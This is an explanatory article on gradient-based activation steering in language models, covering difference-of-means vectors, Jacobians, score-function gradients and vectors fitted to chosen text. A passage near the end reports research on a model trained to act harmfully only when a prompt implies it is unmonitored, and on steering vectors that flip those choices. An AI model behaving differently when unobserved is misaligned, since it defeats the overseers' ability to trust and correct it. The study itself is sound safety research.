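# Gradient-based steering directions for language models, and why they can mislead about long-run behaviour

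## How a language model writes text, and what it means to steer it

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model runs, the experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the values the model is computing internally. Depending on the vector, the model might flatter the user more or accept correction more readily. Many methods for finding these vectors use gradients. A gradient gives, for each input of a computation, the rate at which the output would change if that input changed a little. Someone who wants a model to answer "yes" more often can compute the gradient of the probability of "yes" with respect to the model's internal values, which gives a direction in which to push those values.

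Even if a gradient shows that pushing in one direction raises a behaviour, adding that direction is not guaranteed to change what the model does over hundreds of words. The gradient describes the effect of very small pushes in one context, and it is usually computed from a quantity much narrower than the behaviour of interest, often one that concerns only the next word. To see where the gradient can mislead about long-run behaviour, we need a fairly exact picture of how the model produces text.

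### From tokens to text

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word or a fragment of a longer one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation step by step. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small Meta model used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and works with vectors of 4,096 numbers. An activation is a vector that the model computes inside a layer at one token position.

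A language model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back in. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which points out that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The same is true of a vector that an experimenter adds, which is a large part of why steering is possible.

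Each layer has a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time, and an attention part, which moves information between positions. Through attention, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The last position is therefore the only one with access to the entire text so far, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes.

The last position also determines the next token. After the final layer, the model multiplies the residual-stream vector at that position by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If there were only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.73 and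 0.27. Adding 5 to both logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the logits.

Then the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. (Some experimenters use greedy decoding instead, which always takes the most probable token.) An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 draws, and each draw changes the input to every later draw. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the text before it.

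### Adding a vector

In symbols, steering replaces an activation *h* with

*h* + α*v*

where *v* is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is an ordinary number. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The vector has as many entries as the activation, so 4,096 for the Llama model above, and the experimenter still has to decide at which layer and at which token positions to add it.

The best layer to steer is usually somewhere in the middle of the model, and people find it by trial and error. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested every layer of the 7B model and got the largest effects at layer 13 and nearby layers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran a similar search on four models of about that size. Three responded best between roughly 35% and 52% of the way through their layers, and the fourth, Qwen2.5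 7B, responded best between 63% and 70%.

Researchers agree less on which token positions to steer. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, including each new token the model writes. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) adds its vector only at the last token position, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds its vector at the final token of the prompt, in a layer about two-thirds of the way up the model. Even with the same *v*, these interventions differ, because a vector added at one position has to influence later positions through attention, while a vector added at every generated position is applied again with each token.

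The strength α means little without the length of *v*, because doubling the vector and halving α leaves the push unchanged. *Steering Awareness* keeps the length the vector had when it was extracted, so the size of one unit of α depends on the data. Raj rescales the vectors within a layer to a common length, and also reports the length of the push as a fraction of the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. That fraction is more useful for comparing models, since the scale of the residual stream varies with depth and architecture.

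Once the vector is added, it can affect later text in two ways. First, attention at later positions reads the altered activations. Second, the vector shifts the logits, which can lead the model to sample a different token, and everything after that is conditioned on the changed text. This second effect can matter a great deal over a long answer, and ordinary gradient computations do not account for it.

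### The vector that needs no gradient

The most common steering vector comes from simple subtraction. Panickssery and colleagues start from multiple-choice questions with two options, one that exhibits a behaviour and one that exhibits its opposite. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. They append the letter of the first option to one copy of the question and the letter of the second to another copy, run the model on both, and record the activation at the answer letter in each. The steering vector is the average difference over all *N* questions:

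*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻)

Since the two copies differ in a single letter, whatever they share cancels out. The result is called the difference-of-means vector, and the procedure is called contrastive activation addition. It needs only forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and took under five minutes on one graphics processor. On Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes from the developers) at strength 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45.

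*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that the mean of the differences is the single vector that, when added to every negative activation, brings it closest to its positive partner, measured by average squared distance. This holds for the same reason that the mean of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them. The mean of the differences also beat the alternatives in the paper's tests on multiple-choice questions. When steering for corrigibility, it gave the target answer an average probability of about 86%, compared with 79% for a vector from a trained classifier and 64% for vectors from principal component analysis, which looks for the direction of greatest variation.

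But the theorem is about distances between activations. The quantity that the vector minimises does not include the model's output, so "optimal" here does not mean that the vector changes behaviour more than any other vector of its length. A direction can separate two sets of activations very well and still have little effect on what later layers compute. Gradient methods instead start from the output and calculate which changes inside the model would alter it.

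### Gradients and Jacobians

Suppose a toy model's activation has only two numbers, *x* and *y*, and one of its logits is *f* = *x*² + 3*y*. At *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, *f* equals 7. Raising *x* by 0.1 raises *f* by 0.21, and raising *y* by 0.1 raises it by 0.30. As the changes get smaller, the rate for *x* approaches 2 per unit, while the rate for *y* stays at 3, so the gradient at this point is (2, 3). We can predict the effect of a small push by multiplying each part of the push by the matching rate and adding the results.

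Among all very small pushes of equal length, the one along the gradient raises *f* the most. A push of length 0.1 along the gradient (2, 3) raises *f* by about 0.36, while a push of the same length along *y* alone raises it by 0.30. Gradients are appealing for steering because the gradient of a chosen quantity with respect to an activation gives the direction in which adding a small vector raises that quantity the most.

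Suppose the toy model also has a second logit, *g* = *xy*, whose gradient at the same point is (2, 1). Stacking the two gradients gives the Jacobian, a matrix with rows (2, 3) and (2, 1) that contains the rate at which each output responds to a small change in each input. For the push (0.1, −0.1), the Jacobian predicts that *f* falls by 0.1 and *g* rises by 0.1. The true changes are −0.09 and +0.09. For a push ten times as long, (1, −1), it predicts changes of −1 and +1, but both true changes are zero. The prediction is wrong because it uses the rates at the starting point, and those rates change along the push.

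Backpropagation computes gradients by working backwards through the layers from one chosen output. A single pass gives that output's rate of change with respect to every activation. A full Jacobian is much larger. From one activation to the final-layer vector in the Llama model, it has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses Jacobians from an activation at one position to the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones. Multiplying them by the unembedding matrix gives the approximate effect of a small push to the activation on the logits at those positions. The calculation keeps the text fixed, so it includes effects that pass through attention but leaves out those that come from changing which tokens the model generates.

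### Behaviour as an average over whole texts

Whether an answer is sycophantic, meaning that it tells the user what the user wants to hear, is usually a fact about the answer as a whole. It can open with praise and then disagree, or begin neutrally and give way in the last paragraph. So it makes sense to define a behaviour as a score *s* on a complete continuation. The score may be a yes-or-no check or a rating from a human or another model. Because the model draws its tokens at random, the same prompt gives many possible continuations, and the natural summary is the average:

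B(*v*) = Σ *p*ᵥ(*text*) · *s*(*text*)

Here *p*ᵥ(*text*) is the probability that the model writes a given text while *v* is added, and the sum runs over every text it could write. B(*v*) is the expected behaviour score. If an experiment uses many prompts, we also average over the prompts. Steering at strength α gives an expected score of B(α*v*), and B(0) is the unsteered model's expected score.

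When the score is 1 for texts that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, B(0) is the probability of the behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. It samples 50 million short responses from a small model for each of 20 prompts, because even then a behaviour with probability 1 in 100,000 turns up only about 500 times per prompt. Common behaviours need far fewer samples, but with 100 sampled texts and a true rate of 40%, the estimate is typically off by about 5 percentage points, which can completely hide the effect of a weak push.

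Measuring one token is much easier. A researcher can give the model a question with two answer letters, run it once, and compare the letters' logits. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures behaviour by the difference between the two logits. Raj converts the same two logits into a probability, which contains the same information on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither measure needs sampling or a judge. Both vary smoothly with the activation, unlike a randomly drawn token, so one backward pass can compute the gradient of either.

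An invented example shows how the substitute can mislead. Suppose a model opens half its answers with "Great". It endorses the user's mistake in 60% of those answers and 20% of the others, so the overall endorsement rate is 40%. A steering vector then raises the probability of "Great" to 70%. If nothing else changed, overall endorsement would rise to 48%. But the vector also acts on the rest of the answer. If it lowers the endorsement rate in answers that open with "Great" from 60% to 40%, overall endorsement falls to 34%, even though "Great" became more likely, as intended.

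Experiments that measure both quantities find that they agree only some of the time. Raj's one-token effects were very stable. Across 109 steering settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the questions used for tuning and 0.124 on new ones. Raj then had the models answer 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour, and another model, which was not told the steering condition, rated the answers from 0 to 4. Sycophancy ratings moved in the intended direction, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 under negative steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Ratings for hallucination, the invention of facts, rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 under both negative and positive steering. The models decoded greedily, so each rating covers one text per prompt rather than an average over samples, and nobody checked the judge model against human raters.

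The one-token measure can also miss a real effect. Panickssery and colleagues report that their vectors moved ratings of free text in the intended direction for all seven behaviours they tried. But on the 13B model, the probability of the sycophantic answer letter was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the sycophancy vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) gives the sharpest contrast between steering's effect on a single token and its effect on full replies. In the one-token test, Llama 3.1 8B answers YES or NO to whether a conversation shows some property. The score compares the probabilities of the two answers, scaled so that 1 means steering moved the answer as far as a real example of the property would. For "high stakes", meaning that a conversation could have serious consequences,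 a difference-of-means vector at strength 2 moved the score by 1.34 on conversations from outside the data used to build the vector. When the model wrote its own replies under the same vector, a judge's rating on a scale from 1 to 10 rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On prompts resembling the original data, the rating rose more, from 4.08 to 7.54.

For sycophancy about arithmetic, the two measures moved in opposite directions. At strength 1, the YES/NO measure fell to −0.92 while judged sycophancy rose from about 1 to 9.42, and the text became much less coherent. Each rating averages only 24 replies. The comparison is also less direct than Raj's, because the YES/NO question tests how the model classifies someone else's conversation, and a model could get worse at recognising flattery while flattering more.

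## What the gradient measures: one token, a fixed text, or sampled text

A one-token measurement and a judge's rating of a whole reply can give conflicting results for the same steering vector, as Bajwa and Poesio found, and their gradients can differ too. Before computing a gradient, a researcher has to choose whether to differentiate the log-probability of a single next token, the log-probability of a whole text chosen in advance, or the expected behaviour score B(*v*), which averages over everything the model might write.

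Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a text is a product with one factor per token, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Taking the logarithm changes the length of a gradient but not its direction.

### One token

The simplest case is a vector added at the last layer, just before the unembedding matrix. Write *h* for the residual-stream vector there and *w*ᵤ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token *u*. The logit of *u* is the product of *w*ᵤ and *h*, and softmax gives

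log *p*(target) = logit(target) − log Σ *e*^logit(*u*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), a paper about training models to predict several tokens ahead, differentiates this in two steps. Raising the target's own logit raises log *p*(target) at the rate 1 − *p*(target), and raising any other token's logit lowers it at a rate equal to that token's probability. Each logit in turn responds to *h* through its row of the matrix, so the chain rule gives

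(1)  ∇ log *p*(target) = *w*(target) − Σ *p*(*u*) *w*ᵤ

This is the target's row minus the probability-weighted average of all the rows. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression for steering vectors added at this point.

Suppose the vocabulary is "yes", "no" and "maybe", with rows (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) and probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average row is (0.2, 0.2), so the gradient is (0.8, −0.2) for "yes", (−1.2, −0.2) for "no" and (−0.2, 0.8) for "maybe". The three gradients, weighted by their tokens' probabilities, add up to zero. This must happen because the probabilities sum to one however we steer.

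The gradient also shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits as 1 − 2*p*(target) + Σ *p*(*u*)². With two possible tokens, the squared length is 0.0002 when the target has probability 0.99 and 1.96 when it has probability 0.01.

Formula (1) ignores normalisation. Real models rescale *h* to a standard size before multiplying by the unembedding matrix, which adds one more factor to the chain rule. That factor mainly removes the part of the gradient that points along *h*, because making *h* longer changes almost nothing after rescaling.

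If we add the vector at an earlier layer, the layers in between transform the push on its way up. For a small push *v*, what arrives at the top is *Jv*, where *J* is the Jacobian of those layers, and the gradient becomes

∇ log *p*(target) = *J*ᵀ (*w*(target) − Σ *p*(*u*) *w*ᵤ)

where *J*ᵀ is the transposed Jacobian, with rows and columns swapped. Backpropagation gets this product without ever building *J*, because it carries only a single vector back from layer to layer, as *Backward Lens* (2024) describes.

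The toy model from earlier shows why the subtraction in formula (1) matters. Its activation was (1, 2), its logits were *f* = 7 and *g* = 2, and its Jacobian had rows (2, 3) and (2, 1). Suppose these are the logits of the only two tokens. The second token then has probability 0.007, and the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the activation is (0, −1.99). Raising *x* has no first-order effect on this probability, because it raises both logits at the same rate of 2 per unit. A small push along (2, 1), the gradient of *g* alone, makes the second token less likely, because *f* rises faster than *g*.

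Some published directions leave out the subtraction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* multiplies rows of the unembedding matrix by a Jacobian averaged over a thousand prompts. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) multiplies the token's unembedding row by the transposed Jacobian and scales the result to length one. Such a direction raises the token's logit on average. Whether it also raises the token's probability in a given context depends on how it changes the other tokens' logits. The probability can fall while the logit rises, though this happens much more easily in a two-token toy example than with a vocabulary of many thousands.

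These averaged Jacobians also cover later positions, so in principle they concern more than the next token. But Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' size, and many of those pairs consist of a position and itself.

### A fixed text

The next step up is to take a whole continuation *y* and ask how *v* changes its probability. The logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens, so its gradient is too:

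(2)  ∇ log *p*(*y*) = Σₜ ∇ log *p*(*y*ₜ given the earlier tokens)

Each term is an instance of formula (1), backpropagated to wherever we added *v*. If we add *v* at only one position, it affects the prediction at that position directly, through the layers above, and predictions at later positions only through attention. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) separates the same two routes in the gradients that train a model, and calls them direct and pre-cached.

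If we add *v* at every position, we can arrange the effects in a triangle, indexed by the position where we add *v* and the position of the prediction it affects. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) write the training gradient in this form in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. For 300 positions, the diagonal contains 300 direct effects, and the rest of the triangle contains 44,850 effects that pass through attention.

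Off-diagonal effects can be essential. Wu and colleagues built an artificial task in which the right output sometimes depends on values best computed several positions earlier. In a version where this happened a tenth of the time, ordinary training reached an error of 0.016. Removing the off-diagonal terms from the training gradient raised the error to 0.97, not far below the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero. They designed the task to reward this preparation, and the small language models they tested relied on it much less.

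So the fixed-text gradient can span hundreds of tokens. But if steering makes the model start with a different word, formula (2) still describes the old continuation.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case of this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a four-layer model to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing out its attempts, backtracking when necessary, and ending with an expression that should equal a target number. They then used gradient descent to fit vectors that make a correct final expression more probable, with the model's earlier working held fixed. For a vector added to the working at the last layer, the gradient is exactly zero, because no later attention layer can carry its effect to the answer. But when the model writes its own working, such a vector can change the next token, and so everything after it. The researchers therefore left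 the last layer out of the gradient-based search but kept the vectors they had built there by other methods.

Even where the gradient was not zero, the fitted vectors did little when the model wrote new solutions. In one of the better settings, steering corrected 5 wrong answers across 256 problems and made 3 right answers wrong. Difference-of-means vectors, which involve no gradient, corrected 5 and made 4 wrong, so the fixed text is probably not the only cause. This model may have no single direction that improves its reasoning.

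### Text that the model samples

To cover changes in the words, we have to differentiate B(*v*) itself. Papers on reinforcement learning call the score of a finished text its reward and write it *R*(*y*). The score depends only on the words of the text. Steering therefore changes B(*v*) only by changing how probable each text is, and the gradient is Σ ∇*p*ᵥ(*y*) *R*(*y*). The sum has far too many terms to compute, and in this form it is not an average that sampling could estimate. But the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient divided by the value, so ∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p*. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over texts that the steered model writes:

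(3)  ∇B(*v*) = average over sampled *y* of [ *R*(*y*) × Σₜ ∇ log *p*(*y*ₜ given the earlier tokens) ]

*ARCA* (2026), a paper on training language models from a single final reward, uses the estimate in this form. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, trace it to REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992. The estimate is also called the score-function gradient. "Score" in that name is the statistical term for the gradient of a log-probability and is unrelated to the behaviour score.

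The method is to sample some texts, rate each one, compute its fixed-text gradient, multiply that gradient by the rating, and average the results. It doesn't require a derivative of the rating or of the random draw, so the rating can come from a human or from a program that returns only pass or fail. At *v* = 0, the texts come from the unsteered model. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), for example, uses this method to fit steering vectors while keeping all the model's weights frozen.

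### A two-token example

Let *v* be a single number and let the model write only two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.5 + 0.1*v* and B otherwise. The second is an answer that is right 30% of the time after A and 60% of the time after B. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

At *v* = 0 the gradient of log *p*(A) is 0.1/0.5 = +0.2. Someone who had noticed A at the start of several good answers might take this as a reason to push *v* upwards. But

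B(*v*) = (0.5 + 0.1*v*) × 0.3 + (0.5 − 0.1*v*) × 0.6 = 0.45 − 0.03*v*

so pushing *v* upwards makes right answers rarer, because it moves the model towards the worse opening.

We can get the same slope from formula (3) without writing out B(*v*). A right answer after A has probability 0.15 and a log-probability gradient of +0.2. A right answer after B has probability 0.30 and a gradient of −0.2. Wrong answers score zero, so the slope is 0.15 × 0.2 − 0.30 × 0.2 = −0.03.

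Now let the push also help with the answer, raising the chance of success by 0.05*v* after either opening. The total becomes 0.45 + 0.02*v*, so the best direction has reversed. The gradients of the four possible texts' log-probabilities are:

| Text | Probability at *v* = 0 | Score | Gradient if *v* moves only the first token | Gradient if *v* also helps the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.15 | 1 | +0.200 | +0.367 |
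| A, wrong | 0.35 | 0 | +0.200 | +0.129 |
| B, right | 0.30 | 1 | −0.200 | −0.117 |
| B, wrong | 0.20 | 0 | −0.200 | −0.325 |

The next-token gradient for A is +0.2 in both versions because it doesn't depend on the answer. The fixed-text gradient reflects the extra help, rising from +0.200 to +0.367 for a right answer after A, but its sign depends on which text we picked. In the second version, a researcher who chose "B, right" as the target text would get −0.117 and push *v* the wrong way. In the first version, choosing "A, right" would cause the same kind of mistake. Both texts contain correct answers, and each gradient correctly shows how to make its own text more likely.

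Formula (3) weights the two right answers by how often the model writes them: 0.15 × 0.367 − 0.30 × 0.117 = +0.02. This total combines a gain of 0.05 from better answers after a given opening with a drop of 0.03 from choosing the worse opening more often. Differentiating the chance of success with the opening held fixed gives only the 0.05 gain. Handling attention more carefully would not recover the drop, because it passes through the choice of a token.

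Entesari and colleagues similarly split the gradient of a different quantity, the KL divergence between steered and unsteered text, which measures how far steering has moved the model's predictions. They add a separate vector at each position just before the unembedding matrix, after all the attention layers. One part of the gradient is the direct effect on the current token, and the other is the effect on later tokens through the text generated so far. They prove that the second part shrinks with the square of the vectors' length, so it can safely be dropped when the vectors are very small.

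That conclusion doesn't apply to B(*v*). Without steering, the KL divergence is zero after every opening, so shifting probability from one opening to another has no first-order effect on it. A behaviour score usually differs between openings even without steering. In the example it is 0.3 after A and 0.6 after B, and the loss of 0.03 appears however small the push is.

### Why the sampled-text gradient is noisy

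Formula (3) is right on average, but an estimate from a few texts can be far off because of the variance of the sum over tokens. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove a result about this variance in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. Their proof is about a model's weights, but it depends on the token probabilities summing to one, so it also applies to a steering vector.

The term for one token is ∇ log *p*(*y*ₜ given the earlier tokens). Given the text so far, its average over the possible next tokens is zero, for the reason we saw with "yes", "no" and "maybe". For two different positions, the earlier term is already fixed when the model draws the later token, and the later term averages zero whatever the earlier one was. Their product therefore also averages zero, so the terms are uncorrelated and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If each term has variance at most *C*, the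 sum over *H* tokens has variance at most *CH*, and multiplying it by a score between 0 and 1 cannot raise the variance of the estimate above that limit.

Li and colleagues compare the growing sum to a random walk. They also point out that a single final score multiplies every term, including those for tokens that didn't affect it. A score that adds up over the text, such as a count of flattering remarks, can be worse. Because such a score can grow with the text, Wei and colleagues' limit grows with the cube of the length.

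Adding filler to the first version of the example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that after its answer the model writes 300 more tokens, each a coin flip between two words, and that *v* tilts each flip exactly as it tilts the first token. The filler doesn't affect the score, so the true gradient is still −0.03. But bringing the typical error down to 0.01 now takes about 54,000 sampled texts, compared with about 170 without filler.

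Real text is less extreme, since a steering vector barely affects many of its tokens. A longer text may also contain more places where steering matters, so the true gradient can grow along with the noise. Wei and colleagues measured both in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run, with episodes of 5, 25 and 200 actions. The squared length of the true gradient grew with episode length, but the noise relative to it was still higher in longer episodes.

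They also estimate how many sampled texts are needed for a usable direction. Let ν be the variance of a single-text estimate divided by the squared length of the true gradient. The average cosine between the estimate from *n* texts and the true gradient is then roughly 1/√(1 + ν/*n*), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If ν is 1,000, then 10 texts give a cosine of about 0.10, which is nearly useless, while 1,000 texts give about 0.71.

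### Subtracting a baseline

The cheapest way to reduce the noise is to subtract a number *b*, called a baseline, from every score:

∇B(*v*) = average over sampled *y* of [ (*R*(*y*) − *b*) × Σₜ ∇ log *p*(*y*ₜ given the earlier tokens) ]

This leaves the average unchanged because the sum over tokens averages zero, so *b* times that sum does too. In the table of four texts, for example, weighting the gradients in either column by the texts' probabilities, without the scores, gives an average of exactly zero.

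The variance does change, because *R* − *b* is usually smaller than *R*. In the filler-token example, using the average score of 0.45 as the baseline reduces the number of texts needed from 54,000 to about 30,000. The reduction is much larger when scores are far from zero. If a judge gave right answers 11 and wrong answers 10, the true gradient would be the same, but without a baseline we would need about 13 million texts. Subtracting the average of 10.45 brings that back to about 30,000. A baseline therefore removes the noise that comes from the overall level of the scores, but the remaining noise still grows with the length of the text.

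Han and Hu state that, to keep the estimate unbiased, *b* must be independent of the text whose score it adjusts, given the prompt. A common choice is the average score of the other texts sampled from the same prompt, which Entesari and colleagues use for their steering vectors. Including the text's own score in that average breaks the condition, but harmlessly, because the estimate still points in the direction of the true gradient on average. With four texts per prompt, its average is three quarters of the true gradient.

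Li and colleagues explain that the best constant baseline is a weighted average of the scores. Each text's weight is proportional to the squared length of its gradient, because texts with longer gradients contribute more noise. In the second version of the example, this baseline is 0.47, while the plain average is 0.45. A baseline can also vary from token to token as long as it uses only the text before that token, so a value function, a learned predictor of the final score, can serve as one.

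The three gradients differ in which effects of a very small push they count:

| Gradient | Includes | Omits | Value when *v* also helps the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token (1) | The effect on one token's probability in one context | Every later token | +0.2 for A |
| Fixed text (2) | The effect on each token of a chosen text, including effects that reach later positions through attention | Any change in which text the model writes, and how other texts would score | +0.367 for "A, right"; −0.117 for "B, right" |
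| Sampled text (3) | Both of the above, weighted by the scores of texts the model writes itself, and so the effect of choosing different tokens | Nothing on average for a small push, but an estimate from few or long texts can be mostly noise | +0.02 for the expected score |

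## Fitting a steering vector to chosen text by gradient descent

Formula (2) gives the direction in which a very small push makes a chosen text more likely. A researcher can take one small step in that direction, recompute the gradient with the step applied, and repeat this hundreds of times to fit a steering vector to the text. Vectors fitted this way often outperform difference-of-means vectors. But the target text stays fixed during fitting, so a good fit is only indirect evidence about what the model will write when it samples its own tokens.

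### The procedure

The researcher freezes the model, so that training changes only *v*, and chooses a layer, a prompt and a target text. The vector starts at zero or at small random values. At each step the researcher runs the model on the prompt followed by the target, with *v* added, and computes the gradient in formula (2). An optimiser then uses the gradient to change *v* slightly so that the target becomes more likely. Afterwards the researcher removes the target and lets the model generate text with *v* still added.

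In the toy model from earlier, repeated gradient steps find a better vector than a single step of the same total length. The activation was (1, 2), and the second token had probability 0.007. The gradient of that token's log-probability is (0, −1.99), so a single step changes only *y*. A step of length 2 raises the probability to 0.27. Once *y* has fallen, lowering *x* also helps, so repeated steps lower both. The best vector of length 2 is about (−0.57, −1.92), and it raises the probability to 0.40.

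Without a limit on the length of *v*, this fit would never converge, because a longer vector can always bring the probability a little closer to 1. A very long vector also overwhelms the original activation, and the text becomes incoherent. Two remedies are to shrink *v* back to a maximum length whenever a step exceeds it, and to stop early. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) uses early stopping to fit vectors to speech-recognition models, starting from zero and taking 500 steps. Every 33 steps, the researchers measured the error rate on recordings outside the training set, and they kept the vector with the lowest rate. They also had to match the step size to the model, using 0.05 for one with large activations and 0.001 for another with small ones.

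Fitting a vector by gradient descent takes more work than computing a single gradient or a subtraction. *COLD-Steer* (2026) argues that repeated fitting needs many labelled examples, several passes through the data and a search for good settings, and instead uses the dynamics of a single learning step.

### Making GPT-2 repeat a sentence

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) traces the method to 2019 work on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. With the largest of three such models, fitted vectors reproduced at least 99% of the tokens in the target sentences, but the optimiser was very slow.

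Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) introduced the transformer version in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. For each of 256 sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia, they fitted a separate vector from a random start. Then they gave the model only a start token and the vector, decoded greedily, and scored the output's overlap with the target sentence using BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100.

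A vector added in layer 6 at every position scored 100. Adding it only at the first position still scored 99.8, so attention can carry nearly all the information needed to produce a whole sentence from a single position. A vector added just before the unembedding matrix scored 6.7. A vector at that point shifts the logits by the same amounts at every position, so it can make certain words more likely but cannot control their order.

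These vectors might have captured something general or just stored the words. They were large enough to store the words, since a GPT-2 vector takes up 1,536 bytes at two bytes per number, while a 128-word sentence takes about 900. To test which was true, Subramani and colleagues also fitted vectors to sentences with their words shuffled and to strings of random tokens. Recovery was best for real sentences, worse for shuffled ones and worst for random strings, so the vectors do rely on what the model has learned about language. But the older LSTM vectors could reproduce random strings of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly, so a fit can succeed even on meaningless text.

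To go beyond single sentences, the team fitted a vector to each of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to one review's wording. They then added the difference to the vector of a new sentence, "The taste is excellent!" The output was unchanged at strength 1, a loop about bitter taste at 1.5, and "the taste is unpleasant." at 2. Subramani presents this as the first difference-of-means steering. Later researchers skipped the fitting and averaged activations directly.

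### Fitting to a single example

Collecting hundreds of examples of a behaviour is hard if the behaviour is rare or the model hides it. In 2025 Dunefsky and Cohan, in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, fitted vectors to one example each. They used three objectives:

- promotion: maximise log *p*(*y*) for a text *y* that the model should write
- suppression: maximise log(1 − *p*(*y*)) for a text it should avoid
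- mixed: promote one text and suppress another at once

The gradient of log(1 − *p*) is the gradient of log *p* multiplied by −*p*/(1 − *p*). That factor is −9 when the text has probability 0.9 and about −0.01 when it has probability 0.01. Training a vector to suppress a text therefore produces large updates when the model is likely to write that text and very small ones when it would rarely write it.

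Dunefsky and Cohan's clearest test of generalisation used a model that other researchers had trained to behave well only under supervision. In role-play scenarios, the model picks a harmful action if the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring it and a benign action otherwise. The companion post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* gives the results for their best vector, which they fitted to one prompt that implied monitoring. On new prompts where the model had chosen the benign action, adding the vector switched 93.4% of its choices to the harmful one. On prompts where it had chosen the harmful action, subtracting the vector switched 83.4% to the benign one. The vector had little effect on choices that already matched the intended action: subtracting it changed 1.1% of the benign choices, and adding it changed 15.9% of the harmful ones.

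The researchers who built the test had tried a contrastive vector made from benign prompts only. Both adding and subtracting it produced harmful choices. The fitted vector is clearly better, but the 93.4% figure is for the best of several vectors. Success varied with the training example, although the median vector of length 15 also did well. The model also answered only A or B, so raising the probability of the target text was nearly the same as changing the behaviour.

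In a second test, on Gemma 2 2B, steering removed certain phrases but not the behaviour they accompanied. If someone starts the model's answer with a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and then correct itself. Dunefsky and Cohan fitted vectors to suppress this retraction. "Just kidding!" and similar phrases disappeared from every reply, but the model still corrected itself, now switching from the false statement to the true one without comment. A difference-of-means vector had the same effect.

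It was unclear whether the fit had failed or the vectors had made the text as normal as it could be. One test used the base model, the version of Gemma from before its training as an assistant, to measure how abnormal the replies were. The base model was shown some ordinary, unsteered answers, and then its average surprisal (−log *p* per token) was computed on each steered reply. Replies that stuck to the falsehood were by far the most surprising. Replies that switched suddenly to the truth came much closer to ordinary true answers, and promotion vectors at layers 11 and 13 gave replies that were less surprising still. The silent switch therefore looks odd to a reader but is fairly predictable to the base model, whose training data includes a great deal about Einstein the physicist. The test measures only how predictable a text is, so a low score doesn't show that steering achieved its purpose.

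*One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) adapts the mixed objective to vision-language models and uses a soft penalty to stabilise the fit. The model generates all the training text.

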